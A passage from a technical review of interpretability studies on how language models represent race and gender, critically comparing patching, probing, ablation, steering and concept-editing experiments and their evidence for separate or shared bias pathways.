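| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |

Training on gender made all three models more accurate on race and less accurate on physical appearance, and both changes were statistically significant in every model. The losses on appearance occurred when the text did not contain the answer. When it did, accuracy on appearance rose by 25.1 points in Mistral, 20.3 in Llama and 8.8 in Qwen. Paraschou and colleagues also combined both versions of the questions, and accuracy then rose in every category, which hid the losses.

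This pattern suggests that on questions about appearance, the models became more likely to name a person, whether or not the text supported that answer. That is a fault, but it differs from a stronger stereotype. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers favoured the stereotyped person. Random guessing would produce the same loss of accuracy.

The improvement on race has a similar weakness as evidence of shared encoding. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and half the training questions had no answer in the text. The models could have learned when to choose "Not answerable" and applied that rule to race without changing how they represented race or gender. Mistral also gave 7.6% more valid answers to the race questions after training, so some of its improvement may come from following the format better. The significance tests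 also warrant some caution, because the results for Qwen include a p-value of 1.611, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

Changing the training text can also have side effects. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, trained models on Wikipedia text after removing stereotypical sentences, removing mentions of groups or swapping one group for another. Measured stereotypes about the targeted groups fell, but stereotypes about other groups often became stronger or reversed, even in unrelated categories. The researchers traced how attention carried information through the models and found no large changes. If the biases share a route, changes in that route may not show up in the overall flow of attention.

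## Where gender and race information sits inside models

Shan and Mueller claim that race and gender bias take different pathways, based on experiments that removed SAE features from Gemma models. Other researchers have looked for gender and race information in other models, using other tasks and mostly without SAEs. If models do store the two differently, these studies should show it too.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison. The researchers prompted OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to describe imaginary patients with a given disease. The prompt didn't specify gender or race, so the model had to supply both, and its output exaggerated real patterns. Women made up 98% of its sarcoidosis patients, compared with about 64% in US studies. Asian patients made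 up 74% of its hepatitis B cases, compared with about 21%.

### Changing a patient's gender and race

The researchers used activation patching to find where the model holds this information. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and stored the output of a feed-forward block at the word "Male". Then they pasted it in at the last token of the disease's name while the model read the main prompt. They tried this at each layer and scored the result:

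$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model calls the patient "Male" before the patch, and $p_*$ is the probability afterwards. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it raised the probability to 1.

Layer 18, near the middle of the model, had the strongest effect. The stored activity didn't change the patients' gender at its original strength, but at double strength it made every patient male in the descriptions of both sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis. The text stayed about as fluent as before.

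Doubled activity may be stronger than anything the model produces by itself, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model normally uses layer 18 for gender. A second experiment is more convincing because it didn't amplify the activity. When the researchers copied activity from "preeclampsia", a disorder of pregnancy, into prompts about colon cancer, the share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%. Activity from the word "prostate", at five times its original strength, also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences about professions, with openings such as "The nurse was fired because". One layer therefore seems to carry gender information for both diseases and professions.

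Patching affected race at layer 4 and again around layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer usually had less effect than it did for gender. Ahsan and colleagues then patched neighbouring layers at the same time. The table shows how many patients had the intended race after patching. The single-layer columns give the best result from three patching strengths, and the "with neighbours" columns give the result of also patching up to five layers on either side, at the original strength.

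| Disease and intended race | Layer 4 alone | Layer 4 with neighbours | Layer 19 alone | Layer 19 with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B, Black | 88% | 73% | 49% | 36% |
| Hepatitis B, White | 50% | 61% | 54% | 33% |
| Hepatitis B, Hispanic | 99% | 97% | 12% | 97% |
| Sarcoidosis, Asian | 88% | 71% | 92% | 78% |
| Sarcoidosis, White | 50% | 54% | 61% | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis, Hispanic | 96% | 98% | 17% | 91% |

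Ahsan and colleagues conclude that race information is more dispersed than gender information, but the difficulty of changing race depended heavily on the target race. Around layer 19, adding the neighbouring layers raised the average from 38% to 55% for hepatitis B and from 57% to 80% for sarcoidosis. Hispanic patients accounted for all of that gain. Around layer 4, adding the neighbouring layers did not improve on the best single-layer result on average. Layer 4 alone could make 99% of hepatitis B patients Hispanic, about as good as the gender result.

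The number of labels also makes the comparison uneven. A gender patch that pushes the model away from "female" will almost always produce "male", because the descriptions rarely use any other label. A race patch that pushes the model away from "Asian" could produce any of several labels, and only one counts as a success. Counting how often the model stopped describing patients as Asian would allow a fairer comparison with the gender figure.

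In a later experiment, the researchers patched the whole residual stream instead of a single block's output, at layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race. They then asked the model to name the patient's gender or ethnicity. It named the intended gender about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78% of the time. It never named the opposite group. When the target was "White", for example, no answer said "Black". Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from answers that didn't mention race, which a model may omit more readily than gender.

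### Race cues of different kinds

Ahsan and colleagues took their race activity from explicit labels, but ordinary text often only hints at race. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared direct and indirect mentions of race in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, partly using text from real hospital notes. A direct mention states the patient's race, as in "42 yo AA female", where "AA" means African American. An indirect mention might be a request for an interpreter or a reference to the patient's country of origin.

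For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts race from the model's internal activity. The probe gave a direction in the final layer for each racial group. The researchers then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed close to one of these directions, and listed the words that each neuron made more likely.

These neurons captured different aspects of race. In Llama, one neuron associated with Asian people promoted "Chinese" and "Beijing", while another promoted the surnames Li, Huang and Wang. Others promoted names of groups, languages or Caribbean countries. Probes trained on direct mentions of race mostly found neurons for racial terms, while those trained on indirect mentions mostly found neurons for countries and regions. Some neurons, such as Llama's "Beijing" neuron, appeared in both sets.

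The directions also reflect the researchers' data. In all three models, the indirect direction for White patients pointed towards Russia, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the notes. Notes from a different hospital could have produced a different "White" direction from the same model.

Hu and colleagues next asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect mentions. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, which made up 95.6% of its errors. Qwen made the same mistake in 27 of its 36 errors. Mistral more often labelled White patients as Black, in 16 of its 21 errors. Qwen and Mistral made so few errors that their patterns are less certain than Llama's.

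To test which neurons controlled the wrong answers, the researchers reversed neurons by multiplying their positive activity by −5, which turned a push towards "Asian" into a strong push away from it. Reversing neurons tied to direct mentions eliminated the original wrong label in all three models. The new answer was correct in all of Qwen's cases, 75% of Mistral's and about 80% of Llama's. Reversing neurons tied to indirect mentions left some of the original errors in place. A multiplier of 20 was too strong and changed 63% of Qwen's answers to "Unknown".

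This shows that the direct neurons control the label, but not that they detect the patient's race. They sit close to the output and promote the label's own words, so reversing them may just stop the model from writing "Asian". In Qwen, the direct "Asian" neurons were more active on average for correctly labelled White patients (6.04) than for correctly labelled Asian patients (3.86), so they can't be reliable detectors of Asian patients. In Arad and colleagues' terms for SAE features, they behave more like output features than input features.

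The study can't show whether race is more spread out than gender because it didn't include gender. Its search also covered only the last four layers, so it would have missed an effect like the one at layer 4 in OLMo.

### Race subspaces that only sometimes carry over

If a model had one general representation of race, researchers could find it in one task and use it in another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested this with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit students or hire job applicants whose first names suggested their race.

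The researchers looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the effect of race on the decision. They ran the model on two applicants and replaced only the part of the activity that lay inside the subspace:

$$h' = P^{\perp}h_{\text{target}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

Here $P$ keeps the part of the activity inside the subspace and $P^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. The subspace was trained so that this swap would have the same effect as giving the target applicant the source applicant's name. On new pairs, Gemma's decision after the swap matched the expected one up to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best result for Llama was 72%.

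The best layers were about halfway through Gemma but near the end of Llama. The subspaces were also large. Gemma's had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, which left room for much besides race. Because the subspaces were trained to imitate a change of name, they could also carry anything else in a name that affected the decision, including gender.

To reduce bias, the researchers replaced the model's activity inside the subspace for each applicant with the average across races. They measured bias by how much decisions varied by race for applicants with the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Using a separate subspace for each task, this lowered Gemma's bias from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. They then tested a subspace from the admissions task in other settings.

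| New setting | Original bias | Race subspace averaged | Random subspace removed | Whole layer averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 20.67 |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | 15.19 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | 5.05 |

Removing the same race subspace also worked in hiring, where it cut bias by 63% and raised the acceptance rate by only four points. But removing a random subspace of the same size cut bias by 46%, with a similar change in acceptance, so less of the reduction comes from removing race information than it first seems.

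The fall in the second row is misleading, because the model now rejected nearly everyone. Nguyen and Tan attribute this to the change of format, but their list prompt also raised the university's stated acceptance rate from 1% to 20%. In the third setting, where the prompt stated the applicant's race and left out the name, averaging the race subspace worked no better than averaging the entire layer. So a subspace found with names seems to have no special role once the prompt states race directly. The study did not run this test for gender, so a gender subspace might have failed in the same way.

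### Overlap between different biases

Another approach is to locate several biases in one model and count the parts they share. Chandna, Bashir and Sen did this for two sizes of GPT-2 and for Llama 2 in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025). They scored each connection between model components by how much it affected a biased answer. The most important connections for gender bias had little or no overlap with those for what they call demographic bias. The gender connections also stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the sentence, but the demographic ones did not.

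This is weaker evidence for separate pathways, and for gender being the more stable of the two, than it appears. "Demographic" here means nationality, not race, and the two tasks differ in almost every respect. For nationality, the model continued "Afghan people are so", and the researchers scored whether the next word was positive or negative. For gender, it continued a sentence about a doctor, and they scored whether the next word was male or female. A model could need different connections for these tasks even if it represented nationality and gender in the same way.

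In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) kept the task constant. They gave three small models pairs of sentences that differed in one explicit label, such as "man" and "woman" or "Black" and "Asian", and measured how much each neuron's activity changed. The pairs covered gender, race, religion, age and physical appearance.

Martra and colleagues' results complicate the idea that gender is concentrated and race dispersed. Gender produced the weakest signal of the five categories. In the English tests on Llama 3.2, the 50 neurons that responded most to gender were spread across 12 layers of the 1B model and 18 layers of the 3B model. For the other categories, the top 50 were spread across 6 to 10 layers. This is close to the reverse of what Ahsan and colleagues found. However, unlike the patching Ahsan and colleagues used, counting the neurons that react to the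 label doesn't show whether the output depends on them.

The researchers measured the overlap between two categories by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either. In the 1B model, this ratio averaged 0.183 for pairs that included gender and 0.270 for the rest. Two sets of equal size with a ratio of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so gender shared about 31% of its neurons with another category on average, and the other categories shared about 43% with each other. The researchers mistakenly interpret any ratio below 0.33 as meaning that at least two thirds of each category's neurons are unique to it. At a ratio of 0.33, two categories of equal size share half their neurons.

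Random sets of this size would share less than 2% of their neurons, even if all of them came from a single layer, so the categories overlap far more than chance would produce. Some of the overlap may be unrelated to demographics, because the score uses raw changes in activity and favours neurons whose activity varies a lot for any reason.

Martra and colleagues also set some of these neurons to zero, but they tested race neurons only in the Llama models and gender neurons only in Salamandra, a Spanish–English model, so the race and gender results can't be compared directly. Removing the same five race neurons made one continuation less hostile and another more hostile. The researchers' score ignores direction, so it has the same weakness as ranking SAE features by absolute value.

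Besides the four gender heads in CLIP, Yasser and colleagues selected three heads for age. Removing the age heads lowered the age score by only 0.002, about a tenth of the fall in the gender score when the gender heads were removed. The researchers suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender, but there was also less age bias to remove, with significant differences in 7 professions for age and 19 for gender. Removing the age heads also lowered the gender score by 0.015, more than it lowered the age score. This was nearly as much as removing the gender heads did, largely because the most important gender head was in both sets.

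### The explanation from language

English marks gender with pronouns and titles, but readers have to infer race from less reliable clues such as names, places and dialect. That alone could produce a difference between race and gender, even if models had no special way of storing either.

Training text repeatedly puts professions close to gendered pronouns, which may teach the model a strong and consistent link between profession and gender. But the model has to learn links between professions and race from scattered hints. Strong gender associations would also help explain why so few of Gemma's gender answers changed on the profession lists.

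The way language signals gender and race could also affect how researchers measure them. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) built one steering vector for gender and another for race to check for bias in simulated decisions. The gender vector came from third-person sentences with explicit gender words. The race vector came from first-person texts in African American Language and versions of the same texts in White Mainstream English. This was reasonable for their audit, but if the race vector were weaker or lay in a different layer, the cause could be the attribute, the type of cue or the change from third to first person.

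Their other results show how much the gap between groups depends on the cue in the prompt when the models are not steered. The race figures are the conviction rate for Black speakers minus the rate for White speakers. The gender figures are the rate of "bad credit" predictions for women minus the rate for men. The Saul model was trained on legal text and Fin-Llama3 on financial text.

| Attribute and model | Stated label (percentage points) | Indirect cue (percentage points) |
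|---|---|---|
| Race, Llama 3.1 8B | −14.4 | −1.4 (dialect) |
| Race, Saul-7B | −14.7 | +2.9 (dialect) |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 (first names) |
| Gender, Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 (first names) |

The choice of cue changed the size of the gap in every row and reversed its direction in two. Stating the label had a larger effect than using names for race, but a smaller one for gender. Each name in this comparison was used exclusively for one gender, and the effect of names shrank when the researchers included more ambiguous ones. An explicit label is therefore not always the stronger cue, and any fair comparison has to measure how strongly the model responds to each cue.

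Cyberey and colleagues also built a second race vector from texts that people wrote to express a real or assumed racial identity. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.84 in Llama, 0.70 in Qwen and 0.68 in Ministral. At 0.70, each vector accounts for about half of the other's squared length. Two reasonable sources of text therefore give related but clearly different directions for race in the same model.

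Information about gender can be split in the same way. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama 3.2 3B were 98.8% accurate at identifying whether a message used a writing style associated with men or women, but only 71.7% accurate at identifying the gender of the name at the end of the message. The authors suggest that the model keeps style and name in largely separate subspaces. The gap in accuracy may partly reflect the method, which averaged activity over the whole message and so diluted the name, which appears only once, more than the style, which runs throughout.

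Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a mathematical account of this kind of dilution. Suppose a probe has to decide which of two texts is about a woman and which is about a man, and only a share $\alpha$ of texts contains a clue. In the best case, the probe is right whenever at least one of the texts has a clue and guesses when neither does:

$$\text{best score} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

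If only 30% of texts contain a clue to race or gender, a probe can score at most 0.755 even if the model separates the two groups perfectly, compared with 1 if every text contains a clue. In experiments where every text had an explicit marker, probes were almost perfect for every kind of bias tested, including race and gender. A weaker result for race in ordinary text could therefore mean only that fewer texts reveal race.

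Names are also better clues for some groups than for others. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps some names whole and splits others. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined 12 tokenizers and found that this differed by race and gender. Of 289 names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander women, only 6.9% were a single token in all 12. When a name is split, the model has to combine the pieces before it can use the name, and a patch at one token may miss part of the information.

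### Separating the cue from the attribute

The type of cue in the prompt can't fully explain the difference between gender and race. For both attributes, Ahsan and colleagues used explicit labels as the source and disease names as the target, yet they still found a difference. Shan and Mueller used the same names and professions for both attributes. In these two studies, the number of labels and the associations the model learned in training are more plausible causes.

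A better test would vary the attribute and the cue independently, using one model and one task. Researchers would signal gender and race separately through a stated label, a first name, and writing style or dialect. They would choose cues that the model recognises equally well, so that a difference in cue strength isn't mistaken for a difference between gender and race. They would also compare two racial groups at a time before moving to four. For each combination, they would count how many layers they had to patch to change the group in most answers, then repeat the patch with unrelated activity as a control.

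The possible explanations predict different results. If models store race more diffusely than gender, removing race should require changing more layers with every type of cue. If the type of cue explains the difference, removing either attribute should require changing few layers when the label is stated and more when the cue is indirect. If the number of labels explains it, the gap between race and gender should be small with two racial groups and larger with four.

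First names are the most useful cue for this test because one name can signal both gender and race. Patching between two names that differ only in gender, and then between two that differ only in race, would keep the position and type of cue the same. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) used names to compare the two biases in behaviour, and found more bias by gender than by race across 300,000 answers from six models. The study looked only at which names the models chose, so the patching experiment remains to be done.

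Even this test wouldn't show whether English grammar had shaped the model during training. Researchers could check that by repeating the test on models trained mainly on Finnish or Turkish, which use the same pronoun for men and women. If gender needed as many layers as race in those models, pronouns would be a likely reason it needs fewer in English.

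## How recognising a group turns into a stereotyped answer

A model could store race and gender in different places and still use them in the same way. For example, it might estimate a person's competence from either cue and base its answer on that estimate. Race and gender bias would then share the last steps of the computation, and one intervention there could reduce both.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. Mueller also co-wrote the Gemma ablation study with Shan, and both studies include Gemma-2-9B.

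### Measuring competence inside a model

The researchers wrote one set of sentences that sound like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another that sound like a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Subtracting the model's average activity on the novice sentences from its average on the expert ones, at one middle layer, gave them a steering vector $e$ for expertise. To score a new prompt, they took the activity $h$ at the last token of the user's description and projected it onto this vector:

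$$E = \frac{h \cdot e}{\|e\|}$$

The projection measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $e$, so a higher score means the activity looks more like that for an expert. Scores are comparable only within one model. On the same résumés, the scores average about 67 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.17 in Llama.

To check whether the score tracks expertise, the researchers asked work-related questions from 20 professions and added a sentence stating either a relevant job ("For reference, I am a developer") or an unrelated one. The score was higher with the relevant job in nearly every profession.

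A score can track expertise without influencing what the model does, so they also steered the models with the vector. Each model read 111 résumés for an IT job and answered yes or no on whether to hire the candidate. Every résumé appeared four times, with names suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man.

| Model | Hired with expertise added | Hired without steering | Hired with expertise subtracted |
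|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the hiring rate moved by about 25 points in each direction, which is good evidence that its decisions depend on something along this vector. The result for Gemma-2-9B is less convincing. Subtracting expertise cut its hiring rate by a third, but adding expertise changed nothing, although the model was rejecting more than a fifth of candidates. The researchers had steered this model twice as hard downwards as upwards in the question task, and if they used the same settings in the hiring task, that could explain part of the imbalance. They don't report steering with a random vector, so some of the fall could come from disturbing the model rather than from subtracting expertise.

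The vector may also capture more than expertise, perhaps the general idea of a good candidate. Fuentes and Mueller built comparable vectors for traits such as leadership, motivation and problem solving, and most of them pointed in a similar direction to the expertise vector.

### Race and gender changed the score but barely changed the answers

The researchers next added a demographic description to each question, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They compared the expertise score with the reading level of the model's answer, calculated from sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words. Steering towards expertise had raised the reading level, so the model should write more complex answers for users it represents as experts.

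Race and gender changed the expertise score but hardly affected the reading level. Socioeconomic status affected both, and answers to users who called themselves "high income" were more complex in most professions. When the user also stated a relevant profession, the differences between groups generally shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Llama but often grew in Gemma-2-9B.

The differences didn't match a single stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher competence scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower scores to White men than to other groups. If Gemma-2-9B uses these scores when it answers, they would often favour groups that stereotypes portray as less competent.

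The hiring results don't connect the score to biased decisions either. In Gemma-2-9B, the hiring rate ranged from 76.6% for White women to 80.2% for White men, a difference of four résumés out of 111. Fuentes and Mueller conclude in their main text that the internal signals differed between groups even though the hiring rates didn't, but in their appendix they report no significant group differences in the signals. Which group had the higher average there also depended on the vector. With the general expertise vector, White names scored 0.17 higher than Black names in Gemma-2-9B. With a second vector, built from résumés that did or didn't suit the job, Black names scored 0.53 higher.

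Llama fits the theory worst. Its rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than its accepted ones, 0.17 against 0.16. The researchers suggest that Llama relies more on traits such as adaptability and collaboration. But subtracting expertise lowered its hiring rate to 41.2%, while subtracting adaptability lowered it only to 88.5% and subtracting collaboration only to 85.4%. A simpler explanation is that the comparison is unreliable, because Llama rejected only 21 of the 444 applications.

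The missing experiment would trace one bias from the name on a résumé to the model's decision. Researchers would change the name, reset the expertise score to its value under the original name, and check whether the change in the decision disappears. If it does, the bias acts through the model's estimate of expertise. This would need a task in which the model's decisions differ by group, because there was no clear gap here.

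Shan and Mueller's profession lists also run in the opposite direction, from a job to a group, so a competence route would have to lead from "engineer" to high expertise and then to a label. One could test this by calculating the expertise score for each of the 41 professions and checking whether it predicts the model's preferred label.

### What the strongest attribution features respond to

Shan and Mueller propose a similar mechanism. Their top attribution features respond to dates, code and technical prose, and they suggest this is because the model treats these as signs of competence. They report that largely the same features drive both race and gender bias.

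The evidence for this account is thin. It rests on five of about 2,100 ablated features. Shan and Mueller call these five the highest-scoring features but also say they chose them for being interpretable, so features that are harder to describe may matter just as much. Some of the five don't sound especially sophisticated. One responds to numbers and timeframes, and its sample text is a news item about a footballer's five-year contract.

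The prompts are a bigger problem for this account, because they contain only instructions and a list of words, with no technical or academic prose for the model to judge. The account could still be right if the word "engineer" activates a technical-language feature more than "janitor" does. But these features were found on the name task, where the model had to label words like "Ming" and "Jack". It isn't obvious why a first name would activate a feature for programming syntax, or why competence would help the model decide which race the name suggests.

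If the features help the model follow the required format, as an earlier section suggested, they should be about equally active on every word in the list. If they signal competence, they should be more active for higher-status jobs. Shan and Mueller recorded this activity to calculate their scores, so they could check which explanation fits without running a new experiment.

Shared features also fit poorly with the claim that race and gender bias use "fundamentally different computational pathways". The two findings could be compatible if the model processes race and gender separately in the early layers and combines them in the late ones, where all five features are. But removing the shared features should then affect both biases, and on the profession lists it changed race bias far more than gender bias. The model's firmer preferences about gender could explain that difference, but then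 the ablation results would no longer be evidence for separate pathways.

### Evidence of a shared route in other models

Gamboa, Feng and Lee used a similar attribution method in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) to measure how much the neurons involved in different biases overlap. They gave three models sentences with a missing word, such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things", and estimated how much each neuron widened the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". They compared the top 500 neurons for seven kinds of bias, including gender and nationality but not race.

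Pairs of biases shared 11.4% to 80.8% of their neurons. On average, gender shared 35% to 44% of its neurons with another bias, depending on the model. Two random sets of 500 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would share about 0.1%, or less than 4% if they all came from one layer. Most of the bias neurons were in the last layers, where a shared final stage would be.

However, the method can also pick out neurons that help the model name any group. Suppose a model gives "Women" a probability of 30% and "Men" 10%. A neuron that doubles both probabilities also doubles the gap, from 20 points to 40, without favouring women over men. Such a neuron could rank highly for several biases because the model has to fill in a missing word in every prompt.

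Some of the bias neurons seem to have a general role, because switching them off reduced Llama's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 53.5% to 43.2%. Its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but a damaged model that picked people at random would also score about zero. In Olmo 3 7B, bias fell by 26% and accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the damage isn't inevitable.

A hiring study allows a direct comparison of race and gender in late layers. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models pairs of résumés for 177 occupations. The résumés explicitly stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often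 than non-disabled ones.

The researchers then tested Olmo 3 32B before and after alignment, changing one candidate label at a time and measuring how far each change pushed the model's activity towards choosing that candidate. In the early layers, alignment made almost no difference to any of the three effects. By the last layer, it had increased the push towards hiring by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black candidates, and reduced it by 0.083 for disabled candidates.

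Race and gender therefore influence the decision in the same direction, but this doesn't show that they act through the same features. The researchers measured how much the model favours one candidate's number over the other's, and any cue that affects the choice must eventually change this preference. A shared estimate of competence could produce the same result as separate learned responses to "Black" and "female".

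### When recognising race holds a stereotype back

The hiring results also show that recognising race doesn't always lead to the usual stereotype. In field experiments, employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. The aligned models recognised the label but favoured those candidates instead. This is still unequal treatment, but it means that removing a model's awareness of race might also remove a restraint on its stereotypes.

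Sun and colleagues make this case with the Llama 3 experiments described at the start. Alignment had made the 70B model much less likely to agree with racist statements but more likely to pair "black" with negative words. To find out why, the researchers wrote 9,232 prompts, matching each direct question with an indirect word-pairing task, and varied how clearly the prompts referred to race.

| Indirect prompt, aligned Llama 3 70B | Negative word paired with Black |
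|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 91.4% |
| Told to treat the words purely as colours | 93.6% |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% |

With names, the score was below 50%, so the model's answers went slightly against the stereotype. Telling the model to think only of colours made almost no difference, which suggests that it was already interpreting the words as colours.

The researchers tested this reading inside the 8B model. They copied its activity for "black" and "white" into the question "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color", in place of its activity for "something". They then measured how much more the probability of "color" rose than the probability of "race", so a positive result means the copied activity looked more like a colour. The result was 0.188 for the ambiguous words, almost the same as for words explicitly described as colours (0.189), and −0.345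 for names. In the base model, all three were close to zero.

Restoring the racial meaning, as described in the first section, reduced bias most in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, which lowered the share of stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked as well as training all of them, but training only the last 12 lowered the share to just 58.7%. Early-layer training also reduced agreement with racist statements from 61.1% to 11.5%.

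The fine-tuning is weaker evidence than the copying experiment because its examples conveyed more than the meaning of two words. One target answer said that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "corporate bias". Training on such sentences could reduce stereotyping by making the model talk about discrimination. Fine-tuning a comparison model on examples that use the words racially but don't mention unfairness would separate the two effects.

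Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether recognising race activates the model's safety training. Findings also differ on how alignment affects indirect bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) concludes that alignment reduces overt bias and does not appear to affect covert bias, whereas Sun and colleagues found that covert bias increased. Their finding may depend on words that can mean either a race or a colour.

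Letting a model reason before it answers might also help it recognise that a question concerns race. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning lowered the word-association score by 0.408 in Claude models but by only 0.001 in Llama models. Of the 15 associations tested, the one between race and guilt fell the most, while the one for skin tone didn't change significantly. If recognising race were enough to weaken these associations, the one for skin tone should probably have fallen too.

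### Could lost recognition explain the rise in race bias?

In Gemma, removing the features that tracked racial labels across names made race bias worse. Shan and Mueller advise against removing every feature that encodes a demographic group, and they cite Sun and colleagues in support. The advice is reasonable, but Sun and colleagues' mechanism fits the Gemma result poorly.

The prompts leave little doubt about the meaning of "Black" and "White", because the other two options are "Asian" and "Hispanic". The ablation acted on the job title and did not change the model's activity for the labels in the instructions. Most importantly, the model still recognised the race suggested by names after the two ablations that raised race bias most. The one ablation that seriously damaged recognition raised bias by much less. If lost recognition caused the increase, that ablation should have raised bias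 more than the other two.

The correlation method would also tend to miss a feature that is active whenever a question is about race. Such a feature would be active on every item in a race list, whether the model went on to answer "Black" or "Asian", so it would correlate only weakly with any one label. Attribution would be more likely to select it, yet removing the features selected by attribution lowered race bias.

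A narrower version of the idea is still possible. The model might associate "janitor" with "Hispanic" and then use that association to suppress the stereotyped answer. A feature for the association would then, like feature B in the earlier two-label example, correlate with the label but have a negative attribution score for it. Shan and Mueller could check this in their existing data.

A stronger test would restore racial awareness after the ablation. Researchers could build a vector from the difference between prompts that are clearly about race and similar prompts about another subject, averaged over all four groups so that it favours none of them. The race vector that Cyberey and colleagues used wouldn't work here, because it contrasts Black with White and could push the model directly towards one label. Their method of varying the vector's strength in small steps would still be useful.

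The researchers would remove the race-correlated features from Gemma-2-9B, add the new vector at increasing strengths and record the probability of each label. If the ablation had raised bias by weakening the model's representation of race, bias should fall steadily as the vector gets stronger. A random vector of the same length should not do this. Since Sun and colleagues found that early layers mattered most, removing the correlated features from those layers alone should reproduce most of the increase in bias.

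The same experiment with gender would show whether the restraint is specific to race. If it is, race and gender bias could respond differently to ablation because alignment trained the model to answer more cautiously about race, even if the model stores both in the same way. The hiring study gives mixed support for that idea. Alignment changed the last layer of Olmo 3 32B more for race than for gender, but across ten pairs of models it increased the advantage for women slightly more than the advantage for Black candidates.

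## Choosing and testing a debiasing method for each kind of bias

The ablations in Gemma-2-9B suggest that race and gender bias may need different debiasing methods. The best evidence against this is in Karvonen and Marks (2025). *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* applied one technique to race and gender at the same time. The technique sharply reduced race bias in all four edited models, and reduced gender bias in those that had a lot of it to begin with.

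### One technique for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks used a hiring test much like Fuentes and Mueller's. Models decided whom to interview from 111 real IT résumés, each shown with four sets of names and pronouns to vary race and gender. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

In this simple test, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added text about working at Meta from the company's careers page, the models began to favour Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the race gap grew from about 2 percentage points to more than 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models in 2025, developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points.

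To reduce these gaps in the open models, the researchers used affine concept editing. From a separate set of invented decision scenarios, they computed one direction for race and another for gender in every layer, using the same difference of averages as for a steering vector. They divided each dimension by its standard deviation, so that a few dimensions with large values wouldn't dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. Next they calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction $u_d$:

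$$b_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{d,+}\cdot u_d + r_{d,-}\cdot u_d\right)$$

Here $r_{d,+}$ and $r_{d,-}$ are the average activities for the two groups. While the model read a résumé, the researchers shifted its activity $v$ to the midpoints, at every token and in every layer:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left(v\cdot u_d - b_d\right)u_d$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black-associated names average 2 along the race direction and White-associated names average 6. The midpoint is 4, so the edit moves a token at 5.5 down to 4 and a token at 2.5 up to 4. Later layers then receive the same value for both along this direction. Setting both to zero would also make them equal, but at a value outside the normal range for either group. When Karvonen and Marks tried that in early tests, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

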